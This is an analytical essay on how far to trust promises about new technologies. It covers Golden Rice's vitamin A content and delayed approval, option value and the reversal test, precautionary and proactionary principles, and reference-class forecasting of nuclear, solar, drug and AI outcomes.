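*Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (Zagado, Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports how much carotenoid the rice contains. The researchers, who work for the institutes that developed it, tested grain from farmers' fields after two months in storage. The milled rice held 3.45 to 5.45 micrograms of carotenoids per gram, less than a sixth of the best earlier figure, and about 2.5 after cooking. A small bowl of 100 grams of cooked rice holds 250 micrograms. A two-year-old needs an average of 210 micrograms of vitamin A a day. The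 bowl supplies 66 micrograms, or 31 percent of that need, at the adults' conversion ratio of 3.8, and 109 micrograms, or 52 percent, at the children's ratio of 2.3. Both results are slightly too high because not every carotenoid is beta-carotene, but they are close to the 30 to 50 percent that Zagado and colleagues give.

The evidence therefore shows, even without the retracted trial, that the rice can supply a useful share of a child's vitamin A, but this is less certain for the children who need it. The children in the Chinese trial were well nourished and got a fifth of the energy in their meals from fat, which the body needs to absorb vitamin A. Stone and Glover point out that deficient children often eat little fat and have gut parasites. No trial has yet shown that Golden Rice cures vitamin A deficiency in an ordinary village.

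### Twenty years to a permit

Breeders expected the first commercial varieties of Golden Rice by 2002. The rice reached the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in January 2001, but in a type grown mostly in the United States, so breeders had to cross the trait into Asian varieties. They harvested the first outdoor crop in 2004. Between 2011 and 2013, IRRI and its Philippine partner, PhilRice, ran field trials of the most promising version, but it yielded less than the same rice without the added genes. Stone and Glover wrote in 2016 that the new strains "simply are not ready". Activists had torn up a test plot in 2013, but Stone says in Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* that this was one small plot among many and probably made no significant difference.

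The breeders turned to plants with the added DNA at a different place in the genome. By 2021, according to *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines*, these plants yielded as much as their parent varieties in confined tests in the Philippines and Bangladesh. The Philippine government permitted confined tests in 2015, field trials and use as food in 2019, and commercial planting in July 2021.

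Farmers first planted the rice in 2022 and grew it on 117 hectares in the 2023 wet season. The project reached 1,305 of the million households it had targeted. Of the 694 households that answered a survey, 97 percent said they would add the rice to their diet, but they had just received 5 kilograms free. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit. Zagado and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the legal case was still blocking a wider launch.

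Technical trouble explains most of the first fifteen years, then, and permits and courts explain more of the time since.

### The 1.4 million life-years

The best-known attempt to quantify the harm from the delay concerns India, which has never approved Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, started from an estimate that India loses 2.3 million healthy years of life a year to death, blindness and illness caused by vitamin A deficiency. They used an earlier study's pessimistic scenario, in which the rice would prevent about 9 percent of this loss. Discounting later years at 3 percent a year, they found that introducing the rice in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million healthy life-years in all, about 1.4 million more than the 4.14 million saved by introducing it in 2012.

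Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* treated the figure as life-years lost in India since 2002, and Wesseler and Zilberman describe it in much the same way. But they calculated the loss from delaying a whole programme by ten years, including benefits that would have arrived long after 2012, so the figure isn't a count of children who had already died or gone blind.

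The start date matters even more, because opponents can't have delayed the use of Golden Rice from 2002 if no usable seed existed then. Stone and Glover call the idea that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly" in *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020). They are right, since the version that existed then held less than half as much beta-carotene as the pilot harvests did twenty years later.

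Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had relied on what experienced breeders expected at the time, and that regulation was one reason the rice wasn't ready. Regulators approve each DNA insertion separately, at high cost, so developers commit to one instead of testing many side by side. The failure of the 2011 version gives this argument some support, but for a delay of several years, not one that began in 2002.

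By their method and on the same assumptions, people would lose 1.4 million healthy life-years from a ten-year delay, about 470,000 from a three-year delay, and about 160,000 from a one-year delay. Someone who thinks regulators and campaigners delayed the rice by only a year or two should still consider that a large loss.

Other critics say that supplements already work. In the Philippines, the share of young children with vitamin A deficiency fell from 40.1 percent in 2003 to 15.2 percent in 2008, after the government began giving out supplements, teaching nutrition and requiring food companies to fortify common ingredients. Ten years later the share was 15.5 percent. The country made great progress without Golden Rice, but ordinary programmes were still missing about 2 million children. Golden Rice might not reach them either. Stone says that many of their families have no land for rice,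 and that those in the mountains wouldn't plant Golden Rice because breeders put the trait into lowland varieties.

Doubts like these reduce the expected harm from delay but don't eliminate it. If a doubter gives Wesseler and Zilberman's pessimistic scenario only one chance in ten, the expected gain in India is still about 557,000 healthy life-years. They estimate that promoting the rice and maintaining the varieties would cost about $20 million, which comes to $36 per healthy life-year, not counting the money already spent on development. They value a life-year at $500, which they consider low, so on these figures the programme would be worth trying even at one chance in a hundred.

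### When waiting pays

A ministry can sometimes gain by waiting, even when the crop is probably safe. Suppose planting a new crop gains 10 if the crop is safe, which has a probability of 0.92, and loses 100 if it is harmful. Planting now is worth

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2.

That is better than never planting. But suppose the ministry could instead run a one-year trial that reveals the truth, and the lost year costs 1 of the gain. It would then plant only if the crop turned out to be safe, so waiting is worth

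0.92 × 9 = 8.28.

Waiting is much better, even though the crop was already worth planting. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), thinking of developments that permanently destroy a landscape.

The result depends on the harm being hard to undo and on the ministry learning something while it waits. If the ministry could withdraw the crop at the first sign of trouble and lose only 5, planting now would be worth 9.2 − 0.4 = 8.8. If the year passed without any trial, the ministry would face the same gamble a year later with a smaller possible gain, and that gamble would be worth 8.28 − 8 = 0.28.

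| | Plant now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm costs 100, and the trial reveals the truth | 1.2 | 8.28 |
| Harm is reversible and costs 5, and the trial reveals the truth | 8.8 | 8.28 |
| Harm costs 100, and waiting teaches nothing | 1.2 | 0.28 |

The information alone is worth 8, the difference in value between the two waits with a possible loss of 100. Even if the trial missed a harmful crop one time in four, waiting would still be worth 6.28. With a perfect trial, waiting beats planting now whenever the possible loss is above 11.5.

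A delay can do irreversible harm too. Wesseler and Zilberman class about 74 percent of Golden Rice's health benefits as irreversible, because they come from preventing death and lasting damage to children's eyes. A child who goes blind during the trial year will still be blind when the trial ends. If the lost year reduced the gain by 9 instead of 1, waiting would be worth only 0.92, and the ministry should plant at once despite the danger.

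The Philippine halt nearly matches the third row of the table. Manila Bulletin reported in December 2025, citing the US Department of Agriculture, that government projects to support the rollout of Golden Rice and Bt eggplant had stopped along with the planting. If the work that could answer the court's questions stops too, waiting another year will give the judges little new evidence.

Wesseler and Zilberman worked backward from option value to estimate how much irreversible harm the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense. They got at least $1.7 billion, which they call an indicator of the opposition's economic power. The inference fails for any year in which there was no seed to plant, since the government had nothing to decide. Their model is more useful for judging timing. It assumes an even chance that the fear will prove groundless and an average wait of ten years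 to find out. Under those assumptions, each dollar of feared harm counts as much as $1.63 of ordinary cost. If the average wait were two years, it would count as much as $1.89.

They correctly conclude that opponents benefit from raising new doubts just before a decision. But the same calculation justifies a short wait when the doubt is honest and will soon be settled. Officials can distinguish these cases by asking what they expect to learn by waiting, and by when.

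### Familiar things and the reversal test

People also wait because they prefer whatever they already have, which is a worse reason. *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Doane, Hartman and Woo, 1991) describes two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and the other with frequent power cuts and lower bills. Asked to choose among several combinations of price and reliability, about 60 percent of each group preferred the one they had, and only about 6 percent wanted the other group's. Both groups could be right only if their needs differed enormously.

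The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would also be bad, owes an explanation of why the present level happens to be the best one. Bostrom and Ord were writing about drugs or genetic changes that might make people more intelligent. Few people who oppose raising human intelligence would want to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were ideal.

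They accepted several good answers. Evolution may have set the present level for a reason, changing it may be expensive, and the change may bring new risks.

To apply the test to Golden Rice, a ministry would imagine that the country's farmers have grown yellow rice for thirty years, and that a company now wants to replace it with a white variety that has no vitamin A. The ministry would surely refuse, or demand strong evidence that children wouldn't suffer. If it also refuses to let yellow rice replace white, it needs a reason other than familiarity. It may have one, because thirty years of eating yellow rice would be evidence of safety that nobody has now. But that is a reason to collect evidence, and it weakens as trials accumulate. If the ministry's demands stay the same whatever the trials find, it is probably just defending what it is used to.

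The test is less useful against Tomas, the botanist, who worries that a drought gene will escape into wild grass. Farmers can go back to white rice, but nobody can take a gene back out of a wild population, so Tomas can explain why the two directions differ.

### The proactionary principle and the innovation principle

In 2004 the philosopher Max More, a leading transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities), proposed a rule that accounts for what is lost by waiting, called the proactionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under it, officials should judge risks by science instead of popular fear, count the opportunities a restriction destroys as well as the damage it prevents, and keep measures in proportion to the danger. Whoever wants the restriction bears the burden of proof.

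Much of this is hard to object to. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 already told officials to examine the costs of both acting and not acting, and Sunstein's paralysis objection also rests on the observation that restrictions harm people too. More's principle differs mainly in where it places the burden of proof. The weakness, as Arcuri's argument about incentives implies, is that companies would have little reason to test for harm. The principle also suits risks that innovators take themselves better than risks they impose on others.

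J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle argued in *Knowledge Kills Action* (2014) that the precautionary and proactionary principles differ less than they seem to once people use them to make policy. That is plausible for the moderate versions of each. But the two principles differ sharply when the evidence runs out, because the precautionary principle then tends to stop the project and the proactionary principle lets it go ahead.

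The "innovation principle" came from industry. In 2013 a dozen chief executives, including those of Bayer, BASF and Syngenta, wrote to the European Union's leaders through the European Risk Forum, a Brussels group. They asked that officials assess and address the effect of any proposed rule on innovation. EU ministers endorsed the idea in 2016. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, objected that the Forum's backers included chemical and tobacco companies, which stood to gain from weaker rules on health and the environment. Legal critics added that the EU's treaties include the precautionary principle but not the innovation principle.

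The companies' interest is a reason to read the proposal closely, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. It is sensible to ask what a rule would prevent people from inventing, but the principle treats innovation as a benefit in itself, when people are often arguing about whether the particular innovation is any good. An official who assesses a rule's effect on innovation still has to estimate how likely the promised benefit is, and Corteva's count of one success in 1,671 genes helps with that more than a general preference for new things does.

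Taleb and his co-authors dismiss the argument from famine because, in their view, only ruin counts. That reason doesn't apply to a crop that carries no credible danger of ruin, so the children who go without vitamin A should count in the decision.

### Acting without believing

A doubter can often avoid choosing between full approval and delay by starting with a small, staged trial. People can take part without believing the promise, and some get the benefit while the trial provides the information that makes waiting worthwhile. A staged trial also keeps the possible loss low, which is why planting now was the better choice in the second row of the table.

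The Philippine pilot was staged but didn't measure the most important outcome, children's vitamin A levels. Its developers recorded yields, carotenoids, prices and people's opinions. They gave most of the surveyed families 5 kilograms of rice each, which lasts a household a few days and is too little to change those levels. In the last season, farmers harvested about 3.2 tonnes a hectare on 117 hectares, or roughly 240 tonnes after milling. That would be enough to give more than 6,000 children 100 grams a day for a year, and a tenth of it could have supplied a proper trial. Researchers could have assigned villages at random, as the Bangladeshi eggplant trial did, kept giving vitamin A capsules in all of them, obtained clear consent, and compared the vitamin A in the children's blood after a year.

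According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Chisholm and Clarke recommend "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if they fail at their main purpose. Capsules and a more varied diet protect children whether or not the rice works, so a government that is testing the rice has no reason to cut them. Cutting them in expectation of Golden Rice would repeat the mistake of cancelling the irrigation scheme because of the drought-proof wheat.

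Testing in stages has limits. Insects evolve resistance to a Bt crop over many seasons and large areas, so a few fields show little about it. A small trial next to a wild relative can release a gene into the wild population as surely as a large trial can, which is why Tomas would want the first drought-proof wheat planted where no wild relative grows. Staging can also become a way to avoid ever deciding, so each stage needs a date and a result, both set beforehand, that would lead to the next stage or end the project.

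## Where doubt about a new technology proved right and where it proved wrong

Before a ministry can decide how large a first trial should be, it needs some estimate of how likely the technology is to deliver its promised benefits. The easiest source is the record of similar promises. Doubters have been right about nuclear budgets and most new drugs, but badly wrong about the cost of solar power.

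### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a group of academics and teachers writing a school curriculum in Israel. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts that when all the members wrote down how long the job would take, their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the group's expert how comparable teams had done. He said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The group carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

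What Kahneman called the inside view starts from the plan and imagines the steps. The outside view ignores the plan and starts from how similar projects turned out. Reference-class forecasting is a systematic way of taking the outside view. A forecaster picks a class of past projects wide enough to give usable statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. She collects their results, both the average and the spread, and finds where the new project probably falls within that spread. For the curriculum project, this method would have forecast a 40 percent chance of never finishing and, otherwise, seven to ten years to finish.

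Forecasting from the results of similar past projects helps because planners' errors don't cancel out. Flyvbjerg found that railways cost 45 percent more than planned on average, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. If planners merely lacked information, they would guess too high about as often as too low, and they would improve with practice. He attributes the errors to honest optimism where political pressure is low, and to planners understating costs and overstating benefits to win funding where it is high. Using past results avoids both problems, as long as the people competing for the money don't choose which results count.

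Railways also carried, on average, 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast. Combined with the average cost overrun of 45 percent, this means a typical line delivered about a third of the promised passengers for each pound spent (0.49 divided by 1.45). Road forecasts were much better, with traffic about 10 percent above the prediction.

### Reactors, solar farms and new drugs

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared final costs with budgets for 11,011 projects of 23 kinds. They adjusted for inflation and used the budget as of the day the owner committed to build. The last column below comes from a slightly earlier version of the data in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*.

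| Type of project | Average overrun | Overran by more than 50% | On or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 61% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% | 45% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 3% |

Doubling a reactor's budget would have predicted its final cost better than most planners did. Only nuclear waste stores and the Olympic Games went further over budget. These overruns show how much to trust a planned budget, but not whether solar power was cheap or whether the reactors produced electricity.

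Most new drugs fail too. The American trade association BIO estimated from trials between 2011 and 2020 that 7.9 percent of drugs entering human testing would win approval. Researchers at MIT estimated 13.8 percent from a larger set of trials between 2000 and 2015. Both rates are far higher than in Corteva's maize screen, where one gene in 76 succeeded by the company's own count and one in 1,671 by the strictest. They are still low enough that it is sensible to assume by default that a new drug will fail.

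In BIO's figures, drugs have the lowest pass rate in the second phase of trials, where researchers usually get their first good evidence of whether a drug helps patients. Only 29 percent of the drugs that reach this phase pass it, compared with about 52 percent for the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 58 percent for the large final trials and 91 percent for approval applications. Together, these rates give a drug entering the first phase a 7.9 percent chance of approval, and a drug that has passed the second phase about an even chance. Companies also drop some drugs because they wouldn't sell, so not every failure means that the promised benefit was false.

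### Solar power and the official projections

Doubts in 2010 that solar power would soon be cheap proved wrong, although energy modellers' forecasts supported them. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compares 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall by 2020 with the actual decline. The projections came from nine teams using the kind of energy models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but costs fell by 15 percent a year. A system that cost 100 in 2010 would have cost 77 in 2020 by the average projection and at least 54 by any of them, but it actually cost about 20.

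The modellers called these figures projections, not predictions, because they followed from assumptions. But the assumptions were all pessimistic about solar. Many models set a floor below which its price could never fall, and real prices repeatedly dropped below these floors. Many also capped how fast anyone could install panels. Hannam (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes a new book about a similar mistake at the International Energy Agency, which consistently underestimated the annual output of solar panels.

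The outside view of solar depended on which technologies it was compared with. Way and colleagues find that the costs of most technologies stay roughly flat after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years. A sceptic who asked only how often new technologies become dramatically cheaper would have doubted solar. But a small group of technologies do get cheaper at a steady rate, and solar had belonged to it for decades by 2010, so the modellers' forecasts departed from the record.

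For that group, a simple rule called Wright's law works well. Each time the total quantity ever produced doubles, the cost falls by a fixed share, known as the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20 percent,

cost = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ,

where n is the number of doublings. Researchers tested the rule on 50 technologies by pretending to stand at various past dates, using only the data available then, and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. Over about 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. The test is kinder than real life, though, because it gives the forecaster the true later production figures.

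The rule doesn't fully explain the fall in solar panel costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give a learning rate of 20 percent, a doubling about every three years and a 90 percent fall in panel costs over a decade. Those numbers are inconsistent, since three or four doublings would cut costs by only about half. Part of the rest came from a glut. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, attribute a two-thirds drop in panel prices between 2022 and 2024 mainly to the huge expansion of Chinese factories, which left manufacturers selling at close to cost.

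Solar electricity is now 89 percent cheaper than in 2010, but its cost did not fall in 2025 because higher borrowing costs offset cheaper equipment. Dardour and colleagues expect installation costs to fall by about 41 percent in the decade to 2035, or roughly 5 percent a year. This forecast may not be as overly pessimistic as earlier ones, because it roughly agrees with Wright's law, under which solar costs fall by about 20 percent each time total capacity doubles. At the current pace of building, the world's capacity of around 2,400 gigawatts will take more than four years to double, which implies a fall of about 5 percent a year.

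Forecasters can also be too optimistic. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF has lowered its forecast of 2026 solar installations three times, most recently from 649 gigawatts to 556. Chinese developers must now compete in auctions instead of receiving fixed payments, and there is too much power at midday, both of which are unrelated to how well the panels work.

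### Artificial intelligence: ability and economic gain

Many people expected artificial intelligence (AI) to disappoint. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

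Todd was more bullish than most, but he also reports his own errors. He predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94 percent by September. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He says one cause of his own errors was that, after progress sped up in 2024, he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one. That is often good practice, but the faster trend continued.

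AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to point the other way. The site grades the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five cases are too few to conclude much, since the true share of such predictions that come true could be anywhere from about 1 to 70 percent. The site also picks bold claims with deadlines, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss. That fits Todd's finding that company leaders are early more often than they are wrong.

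Doubts about AI's economic gains have held up better so far than doubts about its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In the consulting firm McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. In November, economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

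These two pieces of evidence have limits. Managers' answers are a rough measure of profit, and some of the gain may go to customers as lower prices or to workers as spare time. Customers were also paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, so they probably expected a return. Gains from a general-purpose technology also normally come slowly. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity surged only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around them. The lack of a large gain in 2026 is therefore good evidence against promises of one by that year, but weak evidence about whether one will come by 2036.

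Doubt about AI's benefits has little bearing on worries about its harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate advanced AI. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life. Because experts can't rule out that AI could cause human extinction, they conclude that governments must not wait for certainty before acting. Treating precaution as a general principle is the most contestable step, since the World Trade Organization's panel on GM crops declined to say whether it had become one. The argument doesn't depend on doubting AI's promised benefits and, if anything, is stronger when AI does what its developers predict.

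### What separates the cases

A solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, so builders find a mistake early, fix it cheaply and avoid it on the next row. Engineers build few reactors, adapt most of them to their sites and learn of many mistakes only after pouring the concrete. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested this idea by comparing four kinds of project built from standard units (solar, wind, pipelines and power lines) with the other 19 kinds. The four overran by 12 percent on average and the rest by 54 percent.

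The comparison between modular projects and the rest is weaker than it looks. All 23 kinds of project were ranked by cost overrun before the best four were classed as modular, and the best four in any ranking will beat the rest. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 projects in the modular group, and they overran by 14 percent, against 15 percent for roads, which were outside the group. A better test would ask engineers who hadn't seen the costs to sort the projects. Still, the gap between solar and nuclear power is so large that it doesn't depend on how the projects are classed.

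A measured trend can also be evidence for or against a promised benefit. Solar costs had already fallen for decades when modellers assumed that they would soon level off, and scores on AI tests had been rising quickly. Nuclear plants have often become more expensive as builders gained experience, so a promise that the next one will be cheap needs unusually good evidence. Where no trend exists yet, as with a first field trial, a forecaster can rely only on the record of similar cases.

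When outsiders can test a new technology, doubts about it can be settled sooner, but they are no less reasonable before the test. Anyone can put a solar panel under a lamp and measure its output, and independent testers can give a new AI model questions it hasn't seen. Drug trials are among the best tests in any industry, yet most drugs fail them. If such a test is cheap, a doubter should run it instead of arguing about probabilities. But a reactor's budget can be fully tested only by building the reactor.

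Promises are least reliable when they depend on what other people will do. Railway planners' passenger forecasts were off by half. AI models reached the predicted scores early, but profits depend on managers reorganising work. Genetically modified, insect-resistant seed protected harvests soon after farmers planted it, but the hoped-for gains for African smallholders depended on donors, seed sellers and cotton buyers. A forecaster can therefore accept a claim about what a technology does and still halve the estimate of its benefit to society.

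### Which past cases count as similar

Every new project belongs to many classes at once, and those classes can have conflicting track records. The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. We can't tell from either figure whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should go, and there may be no figures for Englishmen with tuberculosis.

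Nuclear reactors also tend to exceed their budgets. For a British study, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects sorted 202 nuclear plants by type, so a new reactor's final cost can be estimated from the average overrun for its class.

| Past plants treated as similar | Average overrun | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water reactors | 95% | 19.5 billion |
| All nuclear plants | 120% | 22 billion |
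| Pressurised heavy water reactors | 160% | 26 billion |
| Boiling water reactors | 179% | 27.9 billion |

Half the pressurised water reactors went over budget by less than 47 percent, which would make 14.7 billion the middle forecast. A few extreme overruns raise the average to 95 percent. A government building a single reactor could reasonably expect the middle figure, but it has to be able to pay for an extreme overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that outside the modular group the largest overruns are so extreme that the average never stabilises, however many projects one adds. This is a good reason to use the whole range of overruns in a forecast.

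The narrowest reference class is often too small to use. Of the 202 plants, only seven were the first of their kind and had a known cost overrun, which Oxford Global Projects warns is too few for a reliable estimate. Flyvbjerg accepts that the method is harder to apply to unfamiliar technologies, which are the ones people argue about. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that choosing the class "involves both art and science", and that past results can miss an outcome with no precedent. For example, few forecasters in 2024 could have found a precedent for what AI later did in mathematics.

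*Should we build more large dams?* (2014) avoids some of this problem by fitting a statistical model to several features of past dams at once, rather than choosing one class of dam. Each feature then counts for as much as the data support. This works when there are hundreds of past projects, but with only twenty, someone still has to choose a class.

Anna, the farmer, counted two successes among twenty supposedly drought-proof seeds, and the company answered that both were among the four with a single well-understood gene. If that feature made no difference, both successes would fall in a given group of four only about 3 percent of the time (4/20 × 3/19). The company therefore has a point if it chose the group before looking at the results. But it could also have sorted the seeds by breeder, country, soil or decade. With twenty unrelated ways of picking four seeds, the chance that at least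 one group contains both successes is nearly one in two. Anna should ask whether the same feature also separates good seeds from bad ones in a crop that neither side has examined yet.

It also helps to work out which decision each side's reference class leads to before arguing about which class is right. If the government would build the reactor at any price up to 30 billion, every average in the table leads to the same choice, and the two sides can settle their disagreement later. If its limit is 20 billion, the decision depends on which class is used, so the two sides should settle that first.

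A feature that exists only in a project's plan shouldn't decide which past projects it is compared with. Several companies propose small reactors that factories would produce in series, and their supporters would like to compare them with wind turbines, which overrun their budgets by 12 percent, instead of with nuclear plants, which overrun by 120 percent. The comparison may turn out to be right, but serial production is part of what the companies are promising, so using it to justify the comparison assumes they will keep that promise. Until a company has delivered a run of identical reactors, the nuclear record is the fairer starting point. A buyer who is tempted by the plan can ask the company to pay for any overrun, since a company that believes its own budget should expect this to cost it little.
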